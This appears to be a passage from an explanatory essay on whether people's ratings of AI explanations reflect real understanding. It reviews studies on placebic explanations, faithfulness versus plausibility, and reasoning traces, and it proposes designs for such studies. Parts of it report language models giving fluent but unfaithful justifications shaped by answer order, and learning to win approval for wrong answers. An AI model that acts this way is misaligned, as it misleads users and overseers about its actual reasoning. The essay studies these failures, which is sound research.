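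Each group for the small favour had only 15 or 16 people, so the rise from 60% to 93% amounts to five people. A blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), calculates that for small and large favours combined, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 points, so the rise could easily be chance. The post also criticises later writers for turning the result into a rule that any reason works as well as a good one, although in the experiment a good reason worked better for large favours.

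Folkes reported further photocopier experiments in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason. Two of the experiments also used requests from the 1978 study and did not reproduce its result. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence even about how people respond to requests at a photocopier. It also measured whether people did a favour, and someone can let a stranger go first without thinking the reason is a good one.

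### A diet app with nothing to say

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same comparison with an app that seemed to use AI. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. One group got no explanations. Another got placebic explanations, for instance that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group read that the app used the details to work out calories and nutritional values, and saw the app's level of certainty for each recommendation.

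| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Ratings with placebic explanations were much closer to ratings with real explanations than to ratings with none. The real explanations had some advantage, since six people in that group strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebic group. Eiband and colleagues ran no statistical tests, which was sensible with ten people per group.

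One of the placebic explanations also wasn't quite empty, because it told people they would "reach the best result with the recommendation". The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so their choice was reasonable if they believed the app. Some of the apparent effect of an empty explanation may therefore come from an unsupported claim it contains.

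### Chess tactics and retirement dates

Neither of these experiments tested whether people had learned anything. Two related studies from late 2025 did. They compared placebic explanations with "actionable" ones, which give people information they can use in later cases. The researchers wrote both kinds by hand, so the differences come from the content of the explanations and not from how they were generated.

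In Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, online workers practised chess puzzles with an AI that recommended the right move after a mistake. A placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous". The actionable version was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which names the tactic. Participants then tried up to five puzzles alone. The score for each puzzle was

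score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

so someone who took three moves and 20 seconds would score 0.129, and someone who took three moves and 32 seconds would score 0.102.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, by the same three researchers, 189 people decided when imaginary Americans should start claiming their state pension to get the most from it. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age to claim. The placebic group might also read that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The actionable group might read that the person would live a long time and so should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then decided ten test cases without help, with a bonus for accuracy.

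| Average result in the test | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pension error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both studies, people did reliably better after actionable explanations than after placebic ones. The advantage over no explanation was less certain, as it was not significant for chess scores or pension errors, though people in the pension study did earn larger bonuses. The chess result is also weaker because the researchers excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts. In these, people had not finished the puzzle, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes, so the scores leave out many failures.

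Participants then rated their satisfaction with the practice and with the AI, and the explanations' explanatory power (how much they had helped participants understand). In the chess study, none of these ratings differed reliably between the groups, and explanatory power was, if anything, lower for the actionable explanations. In the pension study, satisfaction with the AI was practically the same for both kinds of explanation, and the researchers could rule out a gap as large as half a point on the seven-point scale.

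The result for explanatory power in the pension study is less clear. The actionable explanations scored 0.30 standard deviations higher. This difference was not significant, but a study with 63 people per group would miss a difference of that size more often than not. The gap in test errors was about 0.6 standard deviations, estimated from the reported averages and test statistic. People may therefore have noticed some of the difference between the explanations when asked about insight, even though it had no effect on how much they enjoyed the AI.

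Neither study found placebic explanations more satisfying than no explanation, contrary to what the researchers expected. The chess researchers suspect that the messages annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. These studies show that useful and useless explanations can get similar ratings, but they don't support the idea that any reason pleases people.

People who made fewer errors in the pension test gave higher ratings to the practice (a correlation of .39) and to the explanations (.32). But they had seen their errors and bonuses before they answered the questionnaire, so their ratings may reflect how well they had done.

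The fraud analysts who gave fake explanations low ratings had expert knowledge and had already worked with reasonable ones. The chess and pension participants saw only one kind, so they had nothing to compare it with. Comparison seems to matter. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people tended to trust a language model's responses whatever explanation came with them, but when they ranked several responses, false explanations lowered their trust.

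### Convincing people and describing the model

People can prefer a false explanation even when they compare it with a true one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing how convincing an explanation is (plausibility) with how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning (faithfulness). They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation wouldn't need it.

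Suppose a model gives a payment a risk score of 590, mainly because of the customer's email provider, but the explanation shown to the analyst is that the delivery address differs from the billing address. The addresses do differ, and this is a familiar warning sign, so the analyst finds the explanation convincing. Naming the email provider would be faithful to the model but might seem odd and get a lower rating. The analyst sees only the payment, the score and the explanation, so they can't tell which factor the model used.

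Someone who can run the model could test the explanation by changing the inputs. Changing the delivery address to match the billing address leaves the score at 590, while changing the email provider lowers it to 430. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar test for text, in which researchers erase the words identified as important in an explanation and check whether the output changes. The law students who approved a biased bail model had no such test and saw only a list of rules that left out race and gender.

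People can catch some unfaithful explanations, so the argument is slightly too strong. If an explanation cites a foreign delivery address, readers who can see that the address is domestic can tell that something is wrong. But they can't catch a false reason this way if it fits the case. And when a model decides badly, a faithful explanation should look bad, so a false one that gives a sensible reason will probably be rated higher.

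Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would decide better by trusting the model only when the highlighting looked sensible, even though the highlighting would not show which words the model used. This might not matter to a retailer, since the tool would still reduce losses, but it would matter to a judge who had to give the real grounds for a decision.

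Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect researchers will always find cases where the explanation is wrong. They would prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input.

### Good reasons for either answer

Language models make this problem worse, because they can write a fluent justification for almost anything. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, attribute this ability partly to the huge amount of human writing in the training data and partly to training on human feedback. Both teach a model what a good explanation sounds like without requiring its explanations to describe its own computation.

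Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which a model had to say whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. It chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the two options swapped places, it again chose B, now "implausible", and explained that midfielders don't usually take throw-ins. Each explanation sounds reasonable to someone who knows little about football, and neither mentions the order of the options. One pair of answers could differ by chance, but Agarwal and colleagues also describe experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which the order of the options systematically led models to give wrong answers and explanations that supported them.

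In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how people respond to such text. They recruited 125 high school graduates to judge answers to hard science and maths problems from an Indian entrance exam. The answers came from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning language model. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw R1's reasoning trace, and another saw a summary of it. Two groups saw text that a different model wrote afterwards, either a justification of the answer or arguments for and against it. The last group saw only the answer.

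| What people saw | Said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | – | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Justification written afterwards | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |

The justification got the highest rating for showing how the AI reached its answer, although the model that wrote it had no part in producing that answer. The trace, which did come from R1 but may not be a faithful record of R1's computation, got the lowest rating.

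Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications persuade people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Their figures don't really show this for traces, because people accepted no more wrong answers when they saw the trace than when they saw only the answer. The justification raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so this could easily be chance.

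For individual answers, people accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful, compared with 36% when they didn't. The reported rates imply that R1 was right about 55% of the time when people found the trace helpful and 44% when they didn't. The rating was therefore much more strongly related to whether people believed the answer than to whether it was correct. People rated the trace after judging the answer, so believing the answer may have made the trace seem helpful.

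### Reasoning that people find hard to read

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the reasoning that people find clearest is also the most useful to a model. The questions were about which events in a passage happened at the same time. They compared four kinds of reasoning text: R1's own traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and short, correct steps that a program assembled from the relevant facts. For each kind, 25 people rated five examples from 1 to 5.

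| Average rating | R1's traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Program's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It was consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

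The paper calls these figures medians, but values like 4.55 are almost certainly averages. R1's traces came last on every measure. Bhambri and colleagues then trained four small language models on each kind of text. Three of the four answered new questions most accurately after training on R1's traces. The program's steps, which people had rated highest, were among the least useful for training.

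The low ratings were fair as a judgement of the writing, since R1's traces are often long and repetitive. But people also rated the program's steps 4.86 on average for helping them understand "why the model acted or concluded the way it did", even though no model had produced those steps on the way to an answer. People had apparently taken a clear argument for the answer as an account of how the model got there.

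The study does not show that R1's traces are faithful, because text can be good training material for one model without accurately describing how another works. The researchers included a rating they call "faithfulness", but its two statements were about gaps in the reasoning and consistency with the passage, which are both closer to plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

### Which steps changed the answer?

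Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, came closer to testing whether a trace shows what mattered to the model. They stopped a model just before a step in its reasoning, let it finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as in the original trace. They did the same just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

advantage = P(same answer after the step) − P(same answer before the step)

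In one geometry problem, the model generated a step about a possible error in its setup of the problem. This step had no effect on the chance of reaching its final answer. A later step, worded very similarly, was about whether it had misplaced point A, and it raised that chance from 52% to 94%. A reader would have little reason to think the second step mattered more than the first.

Only about 2% of steps in the main tests clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues checked whether judges, all of them language models, could pick out these steps from the text. Even the best untrained judge did poorly, so they trained some judges on traces with known advantages.

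When a trace ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the steps that the trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were important, compared with only 8% to 16% when it ended in a right answer. By the researchers' cautious estimate, a perfect judge would have scored about 61% for wrong answers and 72% for right ones, because the measured advantages contain some random error. The judges may have done better on wrong answers partly because the important step was often the one that stated the final answer, which made it easy to spot.

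People might do better or worse than these judges. But someone rating a trace sees only the same text, and hasn't practised on thousands of steps with known effects. A reader's impression that a trace shows how the model got its answer is therefore poor evidence that it does.

Another test shows that a model's written reasoning may have little effect on its answer. A small model judged 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint about the answer in the prompt. Without the hint, 58% of its reasoning traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of its final answer. With the hint, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In most of the cases with a hint, the answer was more or less settled before the reasoning began.

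But a step with no advantage can still be relevant. If a model would always work out a certain sum before answering, writing the sum down doesn't change the chance of the answer, even though the answer depends on the sum. The traces in the main tests also came from small models, so the figures may differ for larger ones.

### When convincing explanations are also more faithful

More plausible explanations can also be more faithful. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) compared six versions of Google's Gemma 2 language model. They tested three sizes, each with and without the extra training that makes a model follow instructions. On two reasoning tasks, the versions that gave more plausible explanations also tended to give more faithful ones.

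Researchers measured faithfulness from inside the model. They changed important words in a question, then copied parts of the model's internal activity from the original question into the altered run to see which parts restored the original answer and which restored the original explanation. The explanation scored highly if the same parts mattered for both. This test is stricter than asking a reader, but it doesn't check the explanation's content. An explanation could depend on the same words as the answer and still misdescribe their role.

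The plausibility ratings came from another language model, GPT-4o, which scored each explanation on six statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and related items. One of these was that the explanation of how the model works is accurate, which GPT-4o could not check. GPT-4o was also given examples of good explanations written by people, which someone using an AI wouldn't have.

Yeo and colleagues urge caution because of the small sample. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about .81 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison is also between models. Larger models and those with extra training tended to do better on both measures, perhaps because they were better at the tasks. How good explanations sound might therefore help a retailer choose between two models, but it wouldn't necessarily help an analyst tell which of one model's explanations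 were false.

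## When are ratings informative, and how should they be collected?

Ratings are most informative when researchers want to know about the experience of using a tool. For example, only the fraud analyst who uses a tool knows whether it is tiring or leaves them feeling lost, and researchers can't find this out from a test. But the analyst can't tell from the wording of an explanation whether it is true.

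### What a test can't measure

These experiences matter even when people misjudge what they have learned. Schuff and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more in classes with active exercises than in lectures, but felt they had learned less. Deslauriers and colleagues think the exercises took more effort and that students mistook this effort for a sign of poor learning. A university that measured only learning would have missed a good reason students might avoid the better classes. Likewise, the retailer needs to know if analysts find a helpful display exhausting.

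It can also be reasonable to prefer something that performs worse. In an older study of data entry, also cited by Schuff and colleagues, people preferred a slower method as long as it was no more than 20% slower. They may have found it worth a little extra time.

When a rating and a test of understanding disagree, the rating isn't necessarily wrong, because tests are proxies too. Baer and colleagues treat the ability to predict an AI as one piece of evidence for understanding, since no single ability captures all of it, and some of their participants predicted well but described the wrong rule. A test also covers only the cases a researcher chose. An analyst who has used a tool for a month may have learned that it does badly on gift cards, but a test about other payments wouldn't measure this.

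### How much can noise explain?

Another defence of ratings is that their weak correlations with test scores partly reflect poor measurement. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that isn't random error. If two measures both contain random error, their correlation will look weaker than the real one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

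Suppose the true correlation between felt and actual understanding is .50, and the reliability is .80 for the questionnaire and .50 for a short test. The observed correlation will be about .50 × √(.80 × .50) = .32.

In the two groups with the worst heat maps in Baer and colleagues' study, guessing alone would produce about three quarters of the variance in accuracy. Only the remaining quarter can reflect real differences between people, so the test's reliability in those groups was roughly .25. If the ratings had a reliability of .80, a true correlation of .50 would have appeared as about .22, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 50 people. The near-zero correlations in those groups are therefore weak evidence against ratings.

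The correlation of .05 between felt predictability and correct predictions in Schuff and colleagues' study is harder to explain by unreliable measurement. Their ratings had a reliability of about .87. Even if the prediction test had a reliability of only .50, the corrected correlation would be .05 / √(.87 × .50) = .08. Sampling error makes the range around this estimate wide, but its upper end is only about .3.

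If the retailer wants to use ratings to find analysts who need training, the full correction also overstates how useful the ratings are. Noise in the test makes the link look weaker than it is, but noise in the rating makes the rating less useful. The retailer therefore needs the correlation corrected for the test alone, which in the first example is .32 / √.50 = .45.

The formula covers only random error, not habits such as always giving high or low ratings. Random error mostly cancels out in averages over many people, so it can't explain why a large group rates one explanation higher but performs better with another.

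### Two scales with some evidence behind them

Silva and colleagues' study, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, is one of the few in which a questionnaire about explanations correlated with performance. In the main task, 286 people answered 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people, such as what someone would probably do next. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong about five. Participants saw one of seven kinds of explanation, or none, and at the end rated 30 statements from 1 to 7. Some statements were negative, such as "I could not figure out how the agent arrived at its suggestions", so people couldn't get a high score by agreeing with everything.

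People with higher questionnaire scores got slightly more questions right (a correlation of .15). With a correlation that weak, about 55% of people with above-average ratings would have above-average accuracy, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The test had only fourteen questions, so it measured accuracy imprecisely and the true correlation may be stronger. If the questionnaire's reliability were .80 and the test's were .40, for example, it would be about .27. But participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, so their ratings may partly reflect knowing how well they had done.

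The questionnaire was less useful for choosing between explanations, because ratings differed between the groups but accuracy did not differ reliably. On a scale from 30 to 210, counterfactual explanations averaged 177 and tables of probabilities averaged 145. People who saw no explanations averaged 158, and only counterfactuals scored reliably higher. Many of the statements were about "the explanations", so this group was presumably rating the agent's suggestions instead. Silva and colleagues conclude that explainability improves performance, but their evidence shows only that people who gave higher ratings did a little better.

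The Perceived System Predictability scale, which Schuff and colleagues published in 2026, measures a narrower belief. They first asked 20 people what understanding an AI system meant to them, and most mentioned being able to predict it. The researchers wrote 60 statements, had six experts judge them, and had 25 people restate the remaining statements in their own words and explain their answers. Some people said they felt neutral but ticked 5 out of 7, so the researchers put a verbal label on every point of the scale. The final scale has six statements.

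Two hundred people then used the scale to rate one of five versions of an invented system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistently the system classified them. The ratings distinguished six of the ten pairs of versions, but not the four pairs with smaller differences. Most questionnaires about AI explanations have been developed less carefully.

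The evidence that the ratings reflect real predictive ability is weaker. In the study with classified sentences, the ratings were associated with correct answers only after the researchers adjusted for trust and other factors. Schuff and colleagues report that the ratings predict correct answers (*p* = .01), but that correct answers don't predict the ratings (*p* = .14). An association between two measures has no direction, and ordinary linear models with the same variables would give the same *p*-value both ways. The two values differ because the researchers' models fit flexible curves, so the association is less secure than the first *p*-value suggests.

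Unlike the scale, an earlier and broader questionnaire about how transparent, understandable and predictable a system feels had no detectable link with correct predictions in the same study. Researchers who want a rating to reflect an ability should probably ask about that specific ability, though one study isn't enough to establish this.

The explainability and predictability scales both correlated with trust at .56, far more strongly than with performance. People's answers on these scales seem more closely related to their general attitude to the system than to how well they perform.

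### Are experts' ratings better?

Most of this evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. *Beyond Satisfaction* suggests, citing other studies, that ratings are more informative when they come from experts in the task. Hardly any of its 189 participants considered themselves experts on state pensions, so it could not test this.

Experts may have some advantage in judging explanations. In an experiment by Morrison and colleagues, which Baer and colleagues summarise, wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. Someone who knows birds can presumably notice when an explanation doesn't fit the picture. The fraud analysts who gave fake explanations low ratings probably did something similar.

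But knowing about fraud does not make someone an expert in the model. The same analysts also became more confident when they saw real explanations, though their decisions did not improve.

A proper study would have experts and novices rate the same explanations and take the same test, then compare how strongly ratings correlate with test scores in each group. Comparing experts in one study with novices in another isn't enough, because the tasks differ too. Until someone runs such a study, it is reasonable to take experts' objections seriously without treating their approval as proof.

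### Start with the decision

Before choosing measures, researchers should name the decision they want the explanation to improve. For the retailer, this could be whether to decline a payment with an uncertain score.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar standard across interpretability research. The paper calls work actionable if its insights guide decisions people would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. It judges actionability by how precisely the researchers specify the action and how well they have tested it. "This could help analysts" does badly on both criteria. "Check the payment by hand if the email provider is the main factor" is precise, and an experiment could show whether it reduces losses.

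For explanations aimed at users, Orgad and colleagues want evidence that people do the task better, that they can understand the explanation, and that similar cases get similar explanations. They cite a competition that shows one way to test what interpretability tools enable people to do. Participants used the tools to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) in image classifiers, and found 49% of the backdoors. This result is clear without anyone rating the tools.

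David Bau, an interpretability researcher, defends curiosity-driven work because nobody knows yet which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this, and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. The standard has other weaknesses for user studies. The misleading account of the bail model changed law students' decisions about deploying it, so researchers have to show that a changed decision is a better one. An explanation can also help without changing a decision. If an analyst makes the same correct choice with less worry, only a rating would reveal the benefit.

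Starting from the decision may also show that people need something other than an explanation of the model. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a simplified version of matching conference papers with suitable reviewers. People who saw highlights from standard explanation methods were more confident but made worse decisions than people who saw none, and most thought the highlights had helped. The researchers then highlighted similar passages in the two documents, which explained nothing about the model. People did better with these highlights than with the standard ones or none. A study that only compared explanations would not have tested this option.

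### Compare with no explanation and an empty one

One group should see the model's score without an explanation. In the fraud experiments, the score alone changed speed and confidence. Without this group, the retailer might attribute those effects to the explanation.

Another group should see placebic explanations of about the same length and layout as the real ones. If both kinds raise satisfaction equally, the improvement probably comes from having some text on the screen. *Beyond Satisfaction* notes that a placebic explanation can restate known facts, repeat itself or go off topic. These may annoy people to different degrees, so researchers should publish the wording they used. In that study, the researchers ruled out a difference as large as half a year in average error between placebic explanations and none, as one would hope if the text adds nothing.

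A separate condition with a false explanation is worth including when researchers want to know whether users would notice that an explanation misdescribes the model.

All groups should answer the same questions about the tool. Only people who saw an explanation should rate it, or the results will include scores like the 158 from people who saw no explanation.

### Include the AI's mistakes

*Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, where researchers designed such studies. In one design, a nurse has ten patients and one free intensive-care bed. The nurse first chooses a patient without help, then sees the AI's ranking by urgency and makes a final choice. One group sees only the ranking. A second also sees what would have to change for the AI to rank another patient first, and a third sees which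 details made one patient rank above another.

The AI is right in 80% of the cases, and the design calls for reporting results separately for cases where it is right and cases where it is wrong, so that overreliance is visible. The nurse's first choice also shows whether the advice changed their mind, though having to make that choice may lead nurses to think harder than they would on a normal shift.

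With 20 decisions per nurse, the AI makes only four mistakes, so it is difficult to measure how well each nurse rejects bad advice. A nurse who would reject half of all bad advice in the long run could easily reject one or three of these four. Such random errors mostly cancel out in a group average, but they make each nurse's score unreliable and so weaken its correlation with ratings. Halving the random error would take 16 mistakes, which means 80 decisions if the AI's accuracy stays the same. Researchers could instead make the AI wrong more often, but the seminar's participants worried that this would turn people against the AI.

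### Ask for ratings after the test

After making the decisions, participants should describe in their own words how the AI works. This should come before any test questions because the questions can contain hints. For example, "What would the model do if the billing address changed?" suggests that the address matters. Participants should then predict the AI's output for new cases, and finally rate their understanding and the explanation.

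By this point participants have had a chance to notice what they don't know. They should not see their results before rating, because results can sharply lower self-ratings, which may then mostly reflect the score. Researchers can show the results afterwards and ask for the ratings again.

Analysts don't normally take a test before forming an opinion of a tool, so their ratings after one may differ from what they would say at work. If the retailer also wants ordinary opinions, it can have a random half of the analysts rate the tool before the test. Whatever the order, participants should do the real task first, because people's preferences can reverse when the task changes.

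Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring self-reported and observed understanding together, to check whether people judge their own knowledge accurately. The self-report items should match the test as closely as possible. If the test is about predicting the AI, "I can predict how the model will behave" is a better item than "I am satisfied with the explanation". Stumpf and colleagues also suggest recording confidence for each item and analysing test questions individually as well as adding them up. Analysing individual questions is a good way to find out what people misunderstood, but one question is a very unreliable measure of a person, so correlations with ratings should still use the total score.

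### Report ratings next to performance

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) advises researchers to collect ratings, measures of behaviour and written comments, and to report the scores without averaging them. The following invented results for the fraud team show why.

| What analysts see | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | "The tool helped me decide" (1–7) | Correlation of this rating with accuracy |
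|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 90% | 30% | 4.8 | .05 |
| Score and placebic explanation | 91% | 29% | 5.5 | .00 |
| Score and real explanation | 90% | 45% | 5.5 | .30 |

Only the real explanation helps analysts catch mistakes (third column), although both seem equally helpful from the ratings alone. An analyst's rating is informative about their accuracy only if they saw the real explanation (last column).

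A single correlation across all three groups would hide this. Pooling can also create a correlation that isn't there within any group. If a good explanation raises both the average rating and average accuracy, the two will correlate across the whole sample even if ratings are unrelated to accuracy among people who saw the same display. The correlation can also change direction between explanations, as it did for confidence in the study by Towers and colleagues.

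Pooling groups isn't always a serious problem. *Beyond Satisfaction* found a correlation of .32 between accuracy and ratings of the explanations when it combined its two explanation groups. Differences between the groups account for only about .04 of that, judging by their reported size, so most of the correlation must come from differences between people who saw the same kind of explanation.

A study needs nearly 400 people in each group to estimate that group's correlation to within about .10 either way. Smaller studies should still report the correlation for each group with its margin of error, so that others can combine the results.

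A retailer can rank several displays without merging accuracy and satisfaction into one number. Schuff and colleagues propose that one system should outrank another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Systems that no other system outranks share first place. This avoids arbitrary weights, but it works only when there are few measures. When the researchers ranked 15 question-answering systems on six measures from a user study, eight shared first place, including an artificial system that gave random answers alongside the correct supporting facts.

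### When a score becomes a target

The real systems in that comparison came from the public HotpotQA leaderboard, where systems answer a question and select the sentences that support the answer. The leaderboard ranks them by an automatic score, which measures how closely the answer and the sentences match ones chosen by people. Schuff and colleagues compared this score with participants' ratings for systems submitted at different times. The two correlated moderately for early submissions, but the correlation was weaker for later ones and sometimes negative.

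The researchers see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Some developers may have raised the score in ways that did nothing for users. The evidence is thin, since the comparison included only ten real systems with five raters each. Later systems may also have been too similar in quality for the score to separate them.

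The study is also about an automatic score rather than ratings, but human judgements can fail in the same way, as they did when the language models learned to win approval for wrong answers. If a developer keeps adjusting an explanation until satisfaction rises, the final satisfaction score is poor evidence that the explanation works. The developer should use a separate test for the final evaluation and, after a major redesign, check whether ratings still correlate with performance.

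### What a good study costs

Few teams have the resources to run all of this for every explanation. Chen and Talwalkar report that the fraud analysts in their collaboration had to take time away from their normal work to participate. They suggest screening explanations first with simulated users. Researchers train a model on the information an analyst would see, including the explanation, and test how well it identifies fraud. If the model does no better with the explanation than without it, the explanation probably adds little information about fraud, and the team can drop it before recruiting anyone. The simulated results were consistent with the disappointing user study. Simulation can't replace a user study, though, because people may overlook information that a trained model uses, or use background knowledge that the model lacks.

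Lay participants are cheaper and easier to recruit than analysts. They are the right people to study when the product is for the public, and they can help find confusing wording in any questionnaire. They are less suitable as substitutes for specialists. For example, the Dagstuhl participants thought online workers could play job applicants in a study of hiring software, but doubted that these workers could convincingly play hiring managers.

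A team with only a few specialists can have each of them judge many cases. Three analysts are too few to measure a correlation across people, but if each rates the explanations for several hundred payments, the retailer can compare each analyst's ratings on the payments they got right with their ratings on the ones they got wrong.
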